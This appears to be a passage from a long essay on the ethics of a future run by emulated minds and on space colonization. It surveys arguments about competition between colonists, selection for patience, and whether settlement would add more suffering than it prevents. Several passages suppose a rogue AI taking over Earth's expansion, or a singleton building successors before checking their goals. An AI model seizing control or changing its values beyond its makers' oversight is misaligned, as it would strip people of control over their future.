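In a 2016 Econlib post, Caplan asked Hanson to rate three situations from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise). Hanson replied that he had written his book as an expert on facts, not values, but he gave numbers. He took the question to be about the whole future, with 0 as the worst case and 10 as the best.

| Situation, as Hanson interpreted it | Rating |
|---|---|
| Humans continue without AI or ems until they die out naturally | 2 |
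| Civilization reaches the em stage | 5 |
| The same, but biological humans die out within a year | 4.9 |

Hanson gave the 2 to a future in which civilization never gets past the human stage, so it does not mean he thinks life today is close to hell. Part of the 3-point rise to 5 reflects what might come after ems rather than ems' own lives, because he explained that reaching the em stage would give civilization a decent chance of continuing further.

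The last two ratings suggest that Hanson cares mainly about how much worthwhile life the future contains and very little about whether it is biological. Losing all biological humans lowers the rating by 0.1, about a thirtieth of what civilization gains by reaching the em stage. Caplan objects that ignoring biological humans makes sense only if ems are conscious, which he doubts.

Caplan thought the extinction of biological humans was a serious possibility. In another exchange with Hanson, he argued that if each generation of ems had even a 0.5% chance of taking everything humans owned, the risk would reach about 40% within one human year, because ems would live through so many generations. Hanson answered that he had offered only a reasonable hope that humans would survive as wealthy retirees, not a guarantee.

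Hanson did not say where an empty future would fall on his scale. But a civilization that never got past the human stage would probably be tiny compared with the best and worst possible futures. If his scale is proportional to value, an empty future should score about the same as a tiny one, or near 2. The best future would then be about four times as good as the worst is bad. Someone who gave priority to preventing suffering would put the empty future much higher on the scale, and a strict negative utilitarian would put it at 10.

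## Whether happy civilizations could compete in space

Hanson prefers a future that reaches the em stage partly because civilization might then go further, perhaps to other stars. The competition that pushes ems' wages towards running costs might continue there. A singleton could perhaps restrain it near home, but light takes years to travel between stars, so no government could respond quickly to distant colonists. Colonists who used some of their resources for good lives might then lose out to colonists who used everything for expansion.

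### Burning the cosmic commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) tried to predict how an expanding civilization would behave, partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. He models space as a desert dotted with oases, such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis, builds an economy there and launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights in empty oases, so each belongs to whoever arrives first. The model also assumes that colonists have varied values, act independently and go through many generations of colonies.

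Under these conditions, the colonists at the leading edge descend from those who moved fastest. Suppose each colony launches 1,000 seeds, and two survive on average to found new colonies. A rival could launch earlier or fly faster by accepting one survivor instead of two, and its descendants would pull ahead. At a stable leading edge, only one seed from each colony survives on average, because colonists have given up all their spare growth for speed.

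They would also devote a lot of resources to making their seeds tougher. If the risk per light year is constant and one plain seed in a trillion survives the trip, halving that risk raises the chance of survival to one in a million. A million tougher seeds would then produce as many survivors, on average, as a trillion plain ones.

Colonists who fall behind find most of the good oases taken. If they keep their ancestors' values, they hurry to catch up instead of building a lasting civilization. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. A second, slower wave could use what remained, but if it moved at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, it would have reached less than half the volume the first wave had.

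Hanson's model in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) predicts how fast colonists move but doesn't cover how they feel. He describes frontier life as hard, with few luxuries, but thinks colonists could still find happiness in it. He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

The later essay offers more hope for regions behind the frontier. After launching its seeds, a colony could leave a few settlers behind using few resources, and the race selects only weakly against doing so. A developed oasis is also easy to defend, because an invader would use more resources crossing interstellar space than it could gain. The first settlers to stay could therefore hold their territory indefinitely, and most of colonized space would eventually lie far behind the frontier.

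Suppose two kinds of colonist are equally common at the frontier, but one leaves settlers at a tenth of the oases it reaches and the other at a thousandth. The first kind would hold about 99% of the settled oases, even though neither spread faster. Hanson thinks such choices could be fairly arbitrary, since the race to colonize does little to determine them. The settlers might use their territory to create good lives, bad lives or none.

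### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012, Carl Shulman replied to Hanson's argument by imagining two civilizations that start expanding from nearby stars at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and the lives they create have little or negative welfare. Shulman thinks the two would be almost equally competitive, because the Eudaimonians could behave like Locusts until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start creating happy lives. If the two civilizations split the universe evenly without waste, the result could be half as good as a Eudaimonian monopoly.

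The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry instructions for what to do after the race. Shulman expects any self-replicating probe to need advanced AI, star maps and a technical library, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The extra instructions might increase that data by one part in a billion. Since the rest of the probe could weigh far more than its data storage, he suggests the instructions might slow it by only one part in a trillion.

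These figures are guesses, but they leave a lot of room for error. While the Locusts travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall only 0.01 light years behind. Collisions with meteorites or chance differences in the distances between stars would matter far more.

Even this handicap would decide an endless race. Over a trillion trillion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a trillion light years behind, and the Locusts would surround them and take nearly everything else. But the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away, so probes can reach only those within some billions of light years.

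Shulman also expects the Eudaimonians' goals to survive the journey. Probes could compare several copies of their instructions and correct any errors, so harmful mutations would be much rarer than in living things. The Eudaimonians could also avoid much of the waste that Hanson predicts. A Locust colony behind the frontier might dismantle a solar system for a one-in-ten-trillion chance of getting back to the front. Eudaimonians might also use up resources early on, if doing so gained them enough territory, but they would stop as the universe filled up.

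Hanson agreed that patient colonists who controlled a large share of the early frontier could end up with a large share of the unburned resources. He added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, also finds that a civilization can expand fast without using up much of the universe. The volume of a region grows with the cube of its radius, so harvesting a fairly small region around its home could let a civilization power very fast probes to distant galaxies. The exception is a close race in which both sides have reached the highest speed their probes can survive. Each could then improve its chances only by launching more probes, which could consume any amount of resources.

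### Extinction and a shrinking share

Bostrom describes two ways eudaemonic agents could be outcompeted. They could lose their resources to rivals and die out, or they could survive, perhaps without shrinking in number, while their share of the population and its wealth keeps falling. He considers the second outcome a disaster too.

Hanson's wildfire argument shows how slower colonists could lose their share of new territory, but not that they would die out. His later point about defence suggests they could keep what they already held. Shulman's main argument, which is about shares, implies that Eudaimonians who start with half the frontier could keep close to half.

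The survival of happy civilizations depends on how well they could defend themselves. Sandberg treats claimed territory as safe because defenders could destroy their own resources rather than surrender them, leaving an invader with a loss. This threat would not deter an invader who wanted to eliminate a rival or hurt its people. Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could hold off more efficient competitors forever, but he notes that some might survive by joining the winning side in a war.

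Defence could also limit what the Eudaimonians did with their territory. Shulman accepts that defence might prevent them from extracting energy slowly over trillions of years, when lower temperatures would allow more computing. He says they could at least use their resources quickly. Sandberg estimates that using resources too early could reduce what they yield by a factor of 10<sup>30</sup>. If so, Eudaimonians who kept half the universe but had to use it immediately would create only a tiny fraction of the good they could have created in peace.

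If colonists do devote resources to good lives during the race, the disadvantage compounds. Suppose one lineage uses a little of its resources to keep its members happy, and as a result its size relative to an initially equal rival falls by 1% each generation. It will be about 37% as large as the rival after 100 generations, because 0.99<sup>100</sup> is about 0.37, and about 0.004% as large after 1,000.

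| Growth given up per generation | Size relative to rival after 100 generations | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically nothing |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| One trillionth | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The happier lineage may still be growing. If its rival doubles in each generation, the happier lineage grows by 98%, so it is outcompeted only in Bostrom's second sense. It would die out only if the rival could take its territory or if it ran out of resources.

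The number of generations depends largely on how far a probe can fly without stopping. In his 2008 essay, Hanson assumes that no probe can reliably travel a million light years in one trip. Reaching the edge of the accessible universe, which Sandberg puts at roughly 16 billion light years, would then take more than 16,000 generations. A lineage that gave up 1% in each generation would have practically nothing compared with its rival.

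Sandberg suggests that stops about 300 million light years apart may be reasonable, which would mean only about 50 generations. The same lineage would then be about 60% as large as its rival. If probes can fly that far between stops, colonists could live fairly well on the way and still keep up. Otherwise, only colonists who postponed nearly all spending on living well could do so.

### Selection for patience

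Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argues more generally that evolution does not favour selfishness as such. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather and defend resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. An altruist who stopped gathering resources early to make a few people happy would lose the chance to help many more later.

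Christiano thinks selection has worked differently so far because animals do not plan backwards from distant goals. They evolved immediate drives instead, which lead them to gather resources and multiply. Human parents also cannot pass on their values reliably, but the makers of artificial minds might be able to. Those who cared most about the distant future would then do most to shape it, so selection would favour patience.

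Christiano compares this to investing. If two people start with equal savings and both earn 5% a year, but one spends two percentage points of that return each year, the other will be almost seven times as rich after a century.

A group can also win a race by waiting to launch. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group uses 80% of a solar system's resources to fly to a destination 200 light years away at 83% of the speed of light, arriving after 240 years. A poorer group that could reach only 55% of the speed of light would take about 360 years. But if it first gathers resources from nearby stars and then launches a faster probe, it can arrive after 214 years.

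Christiano expects people's wishes for the distant future to be mostly altruistic, since few people want a large part of civilization's resources for themselves. He guesses that a future shaped by a compromise among humanity's long-term values would be perhaps ten times worse than one shaped by his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse. He also thinks altruists could create most of the future's value with 1% of its resources, because selfish people have little reason to create large, happy populations.

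But patience helps anyone with long-term goals, including cruel ones. In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) models a population in which patient altruists start at 1% and a fanatical group at 0.2%. Everyone else cares mainly about the short term. If the altruists spread 1.5 times as fast as the majority and the fanatics 1.8 times as fast, the altruists rise to just over 20% of the population and then decline, while the fanatics keep growing.

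Crawford admits that no group is likely to keep such an advantage indefinitely. He also suggests that altruists might hesitate to take drastic action for fear of its consequences, while less scrupulous people go ahead. One of Christiano's readers raised the possibility that minds designed to keep their values fixed would be less efficient than others. Christiano thought humanity would probably get through the transition to machine intelligence with its values intact, but put the chance below 90%.

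In Bostrom's terms, Christiano gives a reason to think patient altruists could keep their share against equally patient rivals, but he does not show that they could reduce the share of patient fanatics.

### Suffering during the race

In his post *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023), Jim Buhler calls the strategy of expanding first and pursuing other values later "preemptive colonization". He thinks it could make many value systems almost equally competitive. But in *What values will control the Future?* (2023), the series that includes the post, he argues that the strategy works less well for people who want to prevent suffering.

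The Eudaimonians would lose little by creating happy people a billion years later than planned. Suffering reducers cannot postpone their work in the same way, because the race itself may cause suffering. Colonists might fight wars or use control programs that can suffer, and someone might corrupt the goals of their machines. Colonists who cared about these dangers would have to spend time and resources guarding against them while less scrupulous rivals moved ahead.

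Suffering reducers could compete much better if they took most of their precautions before leaving rather than along the way. If inspections at every stop reduced their average speed by 0.1%, they would be ten million light years behind after their rivals had travelled ten billion. But if they spent 1,000 years designing safe probes before departure and then flew as fast as everyone else, they would never be more than about 1,000 light years behind.

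Happy civilizations might be unable to compete in space if the fastest probes needed minds that suffered. One of Buhler's readers compared technological progress to climbing a mountain. If there are many routes to the top, people who refuse to create suffering minds can choose a route that doesn't require them, but if every route does, people willing to create such minds will get there first.

A reader of Shulman's reply asked whether a probe running out of energy might experience something like starvation. This would matter a great deal in Hanson's model, where 999 of every 1,000 seeds might fail. Shulman answered that probes would consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computing. He thought that even if their control programs felt terrible, the happy lives that came later would involve far more computing and outweigh that suffering. The reader largely accepted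 this, but a strict negative utilitarian would count only the suffering.

Even where a civilization could be happy and still compete, someone has to choose happiness. Christiano sees no law of nature that makes productive people happy. He thinks self-interest alone could lead to a future of unfeeling machines, or of minds that want to survive but feel no joy. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) starts from the view that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value. It suggests that people might still reach one by aiming for it, much as engineers learned to build aircraft although very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies.

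Any agreement to create good lives or prevent suffering might have to come early. Sandberg warns that colonists cannot enforce common rules once they are far apart. Hanson thinks a central government could discipline the first independent colonists while its own economy was growing quickly, because later, more advanced expeditions could overtake them. Once that growth slowed and enough colonists had a long head start, the government could no longer catch them.

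## Whether settling space would add more suffering than it prevents

Even if happy civilizations kept a large share of space, settling it could increase total suffering. A civilization that filled a galaxy would probably contain more misery than Earth does now because it would have so many more people. Whether that counts against settling space depends on how much suffering the settlers would prevent elsewhere and on whether happiness can make up for the suffering that remains.

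### Two questions about net suffering

People who say that settling space would cause "net suffering" may mean that it would cause more suffering than it prevented, or that the suffering would exceed the happiness. Suppose it created 100 units of suffering and 10,000 of happiness, and prevented 5 units of suffering elsewhere. Total suffering would rise by 95, although settlement would create 100 times as much happiness as suffering.

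This ambiguity once made a disagreement between Stafforini and Tomasik look larger than it was. In a table Stafforini published comparing their beliefs, Tomasik gave a 71% probability that human-inspired colonization of space would cause net suffering, and Stafforini, a classical utilitarian, gave 1%. Tomasik later explained in a forum exchange that he had meant suffering alone, whereas Stafforini had subtracted suffering from happiness. Stafforini had also given a 99% probability that suffering would rise above its level before colonization.

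This question still differs slightly from Tomasik's, because if aliens would otherwise settle the same region and cause more suffering, human settlement could raise suffering above today's level and still prevent more than it caused. Stafforini has since said he no longer endorses either figure. Tomasik, asked to judge by a typical classical utilitarian's standards, put the chance that suffering would exceed happiness at slightly under 50%.

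In another online discussion, a participant reported that Tomasik expected 2 to 50 times as much happiness as suffering, at ordinary exchange rates between the two. Tomasik agreed that the range seemed reasonable. He could expect this even if the odds that suffering will exceed happiness are nearly even, because a small chance of an extremely good future can raise the average a lot. Suppose there is a 45% chance of 10 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, a 50% chance of the reverse, and a 5% chance of 2,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. Expected happiness is then about eight times expected suffering, even though there is a 45% chance that suffering exceeds happiness.

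Tomasik calls the ordinary rates "insane" because he thinks they would allow a few days or weeks of good life to make up for a minute of medieval torture. At his own rates, he thinks the future is almost certain to be bad in expectation. Another participant replied that Tomasik had given no reason for anyone else to adopt his rates. Someone else replied that people treat an injured pet instead of putting it down if it can expect a long, healthy life after a painful recovery. That example supports trading pain for happiness within one life, but not trading one individual's pain for another's happiness.

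The philosopher Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, considers it trivially true that settling space would increase suffering, since nearly every life contains some. He would call the result a suffering catastrophe only if lives were, on the whole, vastly worse than they would have been otherwise. This is a sensible standard for someone who values happiness. For a strict negative utilitarian, however, the increase in suffering is reason enough to oppose settlement unless settlement prevents at least as much suffering elsewhere.

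### Why Tomasik expects more suffering

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), Tomasik begins by doubting that human values would guide the expansion. He cites Bostrom's scenario in which competition replaces people who value fun and friendship with more efficient agents. A singleton could prevent this, but it might have goals that humans find pointless, or lose its original values as it modified itself. Tomasik also cites Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that a singleton worried about alien rivals might hurry to build more powerful successors before it could check their goals.

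Several things must therefore go right for human values to prevail. In *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, Tomasik gives a 72% chance that a singleton of some sort will eventually control Earth. If we assume, for illustration, a 50% chance that its makers are humane and a 50% chance that it keeps their values, the overall chance falls to 18%. Tomasik also doesn't expect great intelligence to guarantee kindness, since many brilliant people know how farm animals suffer and still eat meat.

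Tomasik thinks suffering would probably increase even if humans stayed in control. Some settlers might make other planets habitable for Earth's animals, or send out capsules of microbes to start life there. He thinks this would be a disaster because most wild animals die in pain soon after birth. But making a planet habitable would take thousands of years, and he expects digital minds well before then, so he worries mostly about suffering in computers.

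One danger is that simulations could themselves contain suffering. A civilization curious about aliens might simulate evolution on a vast number of planets, including all the animals that evolved there. Before a war, its AI might simulate many possible battles, much as a chess program examines thousands of lines of play to choose one move. If it simulated a million wars in enough detail for the soldiers to feel pain, it would cause a million wars' worth of suffering before the real war began.

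Tomasik also worries about "suffering subroutines", parts of a larger program that work enough like pain in a brain to count as suffering. A learning process that repeatedly receives penalties might be an example. Such subroutines could exist in an economy of happy ems or in one whose workers felt nothing. Unlike an em, which can complain or refuse a job, a subroutine might have no way to tell anyone it was suffering.

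Settlers could also reduce suffering. David Pearce has proposed "cosmic rescue missions" to help wild animals on other planets. Tomasik thinks the harm from the rest of the expansion would probably outweigh the good these missions did. Nobody has found alien life, and any that exists may mostly resemble bacteria or plants. Environmentalists might want to leave alien habitats alone. Scattering microbes would also be easier than sending probes capable of looking after a whole ecosystem.

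His broader argument is about energy. Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and living things capture only a little of that. A civilization that used 1% of the Sun's output would have more than 20 million times as much energy as reaches Earth. Even if it ended all suffering in nature, it would have to keep suffering per unit of energy extremely low to avoid increasing the total.

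Tomasik estimates a roughly 70% chance that colonizing space would cause more suffering than it reduced. The other 30% or so includes cases in which settlers stop aliens from causing greater harm or make an unforeseen discovery. For example, he gives perhaps a 10% chance that, after enough reflection, he would conclude that much of the physical world already contains suffering. If so, an advanced civilization might find ways to redesign the processes that cause it.

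These probabilities are very rough. Tomasik describes most of the figures in his summary as quick, intuitive guesses. Anthis (2021) also calls his answers tentative in *My Answers to the Big Questions*, a similar list that he last updated in March 2026.

### Whether aliens would settle space instead

If humans stayed home, another civilization might settle the same region and treat its inhabitants worse. In a simple example from Tomasik that counts only suffering, settlement guided by human values scores −0.5 and settlement by aliens scores −1. If *P* is the chance that aliens would come, staying home has an expected score of −*P*, so humans should settle space if *P* is above 0.5.

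But human values might not stay in charge. Suppose there is a 50% chance that harsher forces, such as ruthless competition or a rogue AI, would take over Earth's expansion and make it as bad as the aliens'. Settling space then has an expected score of

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75

so *P* must exceed 0.75. Tomasik suspects that 50% is too low. If the chance of a takeover were 80%, *P* would have to exceed 0.9.

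He then allows for a rogue AI that causes more or less suffering than the aliens would. He calls the value of colonization by such an AI *H*, so *H* is negative if it adds suffering. He also assumes that the aliens have the same 50% chance of losing control to a rogue AI of their own. Human settlement is better if

0.5*H* − 0.25 > *P* × (0.5*H* − 0.5)

which, for any *H* below 1, simplifies to

*P* > (*H* − 0.5)/(*H* − 1)

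| Value of colonization by a rogue AI (*H*) | Chance of alien settlement needed to justify human settlement |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than 50% |
| −0.5 | More than 67% |
| −1 | More than 75% |
| −5 | More than 92% |

The threshold rises as rogue AI becomes more harmful, even though humans and aliens are equally likely to produce one. This is because humans certainly run that risk if they settle space, but otherwise it arises only if aliens come.

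Tomasik thinks a probability above 75% that aliens would come is hard to justify. In his summary, he gives 67% to the "Rare Earth" explanation for why nobody has seen aliens, that planets suited to complex life are very rare. Other researchers are more confident that aliens would come. Hanson's model of expanding civilizations, for instance, implies a high probability.

The calculation also assumes that humans would be kinder than aliens. Tomasik thinks this is plausible, partly because people tend to agree with the morals they grew up with. But minds made by humans would probably resemble human minds, so more of them might be capable of what humans recognize as suffering. Aliens who arrived later would also reach less of the expanding universe. If they could settle only 80% of what humans could, the 75% threshold would rise to about 94%.

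### The Omelas argument

In Le Guin's city of Omelas, everyone's happiness depends on one child's misery. Tomasik argues in *Omelas and Space Colonization* that people who think Omelas should not exist should also reconsider their support for settling space, because a space civilization would probably contain a much higher proportion of suffering than Omelas and might contain more suffering than happiness.

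One objection is that nobody has to suffer in space, whereas the happiness of Omelas depends on the child's misery. Tomasik answers that the people of Omelas don't want the child to suffer either, and that settlers could never reduce the risk of terrible outcomes to zero. With enough people, even a tiny risk to each makes it nearly certain that some will suffer. If 10<sup>20</sup> people eventually lived, and each had an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of a life of torment, about 100 million people would have such lives.

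He asks why anyone who would refuse to torture a person to create happy people would set up conditions in which nature or society did the torturing. Many people see a moral difference. A city that builds a road expects some deaths, but few would compare its engineers to murderers. The usual justification is that everyone who uses the road benefits from it and accepts some risk. A tormented em in a distant galaxy might not have benefited from space settlement or agreed to its risks.

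Tomasik says the comparison should matter to people whatever their reason for rejecting Omelas, but that goes too far. Someone who objects because the city uses the child could accept a future in which some people suffer by accident and everyone else tries to help them. The argument is stronger for people who think the city's happiness can't make up for the child's suffering. Tomasik himself holds roughly that view, although since 2022 he has again given happiness a tiny amount of value in its own right.

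### The case for a good future

Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argued in 2018 that reducing the risk of human extinction is probably good on most views concerned with welfare. They first modelled a future in which today's world spreads into space, with its humans, farmed animals and wild animals. Total welfare was positive when they weighted animals by number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number.

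A human, with about 86 billion neurons, counts about 620,000 times as much as a fruit fly on the first method, but only about 790 times as much on the second. Other uncertain assumptions in the model could also reverse the result, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more weight on a general argument about values. Future people might want what we would want after careful reflection, unrelated things, or exactly the opposite. The last seems least likely, so people with powerful technology would spend more effort creating what we value than creating what we think is bad.

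But people can cause immense suffering without wanting to. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept this, and give factory farming as an example. They assume that accidental effects on powerless digital workers would be as likely to help as to harm, and that a little concern for those workers could then make a big difference. One reader objected that breeding farmed chickens for more meat and eggs has given them chronic pain and other illnesses that their wild relatives mostly lack.

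Gottlieb is more hopeful about this kind of suffering. He argues that meat eaters want the taste, so most would presumably accept laboratory-grown meat if it were cheap and equally good. By the same reasoning, an employer might remove Ruth's dread if the dread didn't improve her work.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who prioritises preventing suffering, argued in a detailed 2021 critique that someone predicting the future in 1921 could have expected moral progress and still failed to foresee the growth of factory farming. Future people might treat digital minds equally badly, since such minds would be even less like humans than farm animals are. In his view, more time to think might not help either, because a civilization that survives and expands will tend to hold values that favour creating more life.

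He also thinks good futures may be harder to create than bad ones. Many people want a world with friendship, knowledge, variety and freedom as well as pleasure, and might see little value in a world that lacked any one of these. Intense pain, however, is bad on its own. So a civilization that got most things right could still produce little of what these people value, along with plenty of suffering.

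DiGiovanni makes a similar point about wildlife. Even a one-in-a-million chance that settlers would spread or simulate wildlife on the scale of a million Earths would add one Earth's worth of wild-animal suffering in expectation. That is as much as humanity could prevent by ending all wild-animal suffering on Earth.

The two sides also disagree about how much existing suffering future people would relieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz made a rough estimate that future people would relieve more than they created, assuming they spent 40 times as much effort on goals we would approve of as on opposite ones. DiGiovanni thinks the ratio should be at most 10, and calculates that this change alone would reverse the result. Nobody has direct evidence for either figure.

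Brauner and Grosse-Holz give little weight to the possibility that a surviving humanity could later choose not to settle space. They argue that people wise enough to refuse for moral reasons would probably have settled it fairly well anyway, while cruel or indifferent people would go ahead regardless.

Efforts to prevent extinction can also affect what kind of civilization survives. In an early essay, Tomasik guessed that for each nuclear war that permanently ended technological progress, about 40 others would leave a damaged and perhaps crueller civilization that could still reach space. On that guess, preventing nuclear war would make space settlement slightly more likely but also more humane. He chose numbers that made the two effects cancel out, and later said he was less convinced by the argument. DiGiovanni agrees that people worried about suffering have reason to prevent disasters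 that would destroy international cooperation.

### War between colonies

Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, thinks settling space would make catastrophic war hard to avoid. In a 2018 essay for Nautilus, Torres argues that people on different planets would evolve, or redesign themselves, into species with different minds, cultures and religions. These species might struggle to communicate, or even to tell whether the others were conscious. Each species would have reason to arm itself, and its neighbours might mistake its defences for preparations to attack.

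On Earth, police and courts help prevent such spirals of fear, as the philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century. Torres doubts that any government could do this across interstellar distances. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to reach the Gliese 581 planetary system, and its report of safe arrival would take another 20 years to come back. Gottlieb cites an estimate, based on historical empires, that governments can cope with one-way message delays of up to about three months, but a message travelling at the speed of light would take more than four years to reach even the nearest star beyond the Sun.

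Torres also expects the threat of retaliation to fail to deter attacks. With a vast number of civilizations, a victim might not know who had attacked it, and powerful weapons might destroy it before it could respond. Even a peaceful civilization might strike first out of fear. Torres concludes that any delay in colonization is desirable, and that longer delays are better.

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018), replies that distance could just as easily prevent war. Colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have far less to fight about than people on a crowded Earth. He also objects to basing policy on a long chain of events that are each merely possible, because the same reasoning would justify extreme caution about many ordinary activities.

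In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Cirkovic (2018) makes a more detailed case against Torres. Like Hanson and Sandberg, he expects invaders to lose more than they gain, and he adds that they could take any of billions of undefended stars instead. He dismisses a weapon that could destroy a whole galaxy, because scattering the Milky Way's stars would take tens of millions of years and more energy than converting 3,000 Suns entirely into energy would release.

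Cirkovic adds that new kinds of minds and cultures would develop even if everyone stayed on Earth, where enemies could reach each other more easily. If Torres is right that interstellar civilizations attack out of fear, a humanity confined to Earth would also be an easy target for aliens. Torres avoids this last objection only by assuming that no other civilization can colonize space.

Cirkovic also expects minds that no longer depend on biology to lose the aggression that natural selection produced. This is less convincing for ems, because they would begin with human motives and competition between copies would continue to favour whatever traits helped them multiply. His points about distance and defence don't depend on ems becoming less aggressive.

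For someone who cares only about suffering, the type of conflict matters as much as its likelihood. A weapon that killed everyone instantly might cause little suffering, while a million-year stalemate in which both sides tortured captives or simulated countless battles could cause a great deal without ending either civilization.

### Improving the future instead of prolonging it

Recent work gives more attention to how good a surviving civilization would be. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill supposes that a world has an 80% chance of surviving this century and, if it survives, will achieve 10% of the value of the best feasible future. Its expected value is then 8% of the maximum. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10%, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain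 36 times as large.

This comparison assumes that survival is good on average. If a surviving future were instead worth −10%, guaranteeing survival would lower the expected value from −8% to −10%, but making the future better would still help. People who disagree about whether humanity should expand can therefore agree on trying to improve whatever civilization results.

Jacy Reese Anthis had reached a more pessimistic view in a 2022 essay, although he gives equal weight to happiness and suffering. He listed arguments on both sides, scored each one, and combined the scores in several ways. Human expansion came out as highly negative about 30% of the time, slightly negative 40%, slightly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. Pessimism about space therefore doesn't require a suffering-focused ethics, though the scores were Anthis's own judgements.

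### Why Tomasik recommends compromise

Tomasik thinks colonization is probably bad, yet he advises people who share that view not to fight it. He expects that somebody will keep developing the technology and that whoever does will eventually hold most of the world's power. Only a global catastrophe or a world government that banned the technology could stop them. Most people would hate either outcome, and even a peaceful world government would probably fall eventually.

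He proposes a bargain in which suffering reducers let others settle space in return for stronger protection against suffering. Suppose they had a 1% chance of preventing colonization, or a 50% chance of persuading settlers to adopt rules that halved the suffering it caused. The first approach would prevent 1% of the expected suffering and the second 25%. The bargain would also be the better choice if Tomasik were wrong and colonization prevented more suffering than it caused.

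Some agreements could start now. If one donor planned to give $1,000 to promote space colonization and another planned to give $1,000 to oppose it, they could both give the money to a project they agree on instead. Tomasik compares the wider conflict to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by cheating, but both do better if they cooperate. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, the most successful strategies never cheated first. Tomasik adds that suffering reducers should be ready to withdraw cooperation temporarily if the other side ignores their concerns.

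Hostile tactics could also make the public associate concern about suffering with fanaticism, even though nearly everyone wants to prevent suffering to some extent. DiGiovanni likewise argues strongly against any attempt to increase the risk of extinction, partly because it would discredit the cause and could lead to other disasters.

Settlers may have little reason to accept such a bargain, because suffering reducers are few and may have little to offer. Suffering reducers' best hope is to ask for things that require almost no sacrifice from settlers, such as not exporting wildlife and not running simulations in which anyone suffers. A participant in one discussion suggested that negative utilitarians could accept many very different futures as long as nobody's experience fell below neutral. Classical utilitarians could still fill such a future with happiness.

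No one could enforce the bargain at a distance, so the settlers would have to build its terms into their probes and digital minds before leaving, while others could still inspect them. Subroutines would be the hardest part of the bargain, because both sides would first have to agree on which programs could suffer.

### How the lives of ems would change the verdict

Suppose ems did most of the work in a space civilization. Whether they suffered, felt nothing or were content would affect the answers to the two questions about net suffering differently.

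| Typical em's life | Would settlement cause more suffering than it prevented? | Would suffering exceed happiness? |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering | Almost certainly, unless aliens would do worse | Yes |
| Indifference | Depends on simulations, victims and what the settlers displaced | Depends on the few beings who could feel |
| Contentment | Probably, because some ems would still suffer | Probably not, at ordinary exchange rates |

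If suffering were widespread among ems, nearly everyone would oppose settlement, including classical utilitarians. The main exception would be if aliens were likely to come and do worse. In Tomasik's formula, *H* can stand for an expansion run by ruthless em companies as well as one run by a rogue AI. If *H* were −5, human settlement would be justified only if the chance of alien settlement exceeded 92%.

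People would disagree most about settling space if ems were contented. A classical utilitarian would have a strong reason to settle as much of it as possible, but each newly settled star would also add beings who suffer. If such an economy scored −0.1 for suffering, Tomasik's threshold would be about 55%, so a strict negative utilitarian would still oppose settlement unless the chance of aliens coming was higher than that.

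If the workers felt nothing, suffering reducers would have less reason to fear settlement, and classical utilitarians would have less reason to hope for it. With *H* at 0, the threshold would still be 50%, because Tomasik also allows for a future guided by human values, which he scores at −0.5. If the unfeeling workers also displaced suffering animals or prevented a crueller civilization from expanding, settlement could reduce total suffering.

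Ems who wanted to live but felt neither good nor bad would be harder to judge. A hedonist would see no value in adding them, while someone who thinks a good life consists of getting what one wants would have a reason to fill galaxies with them.
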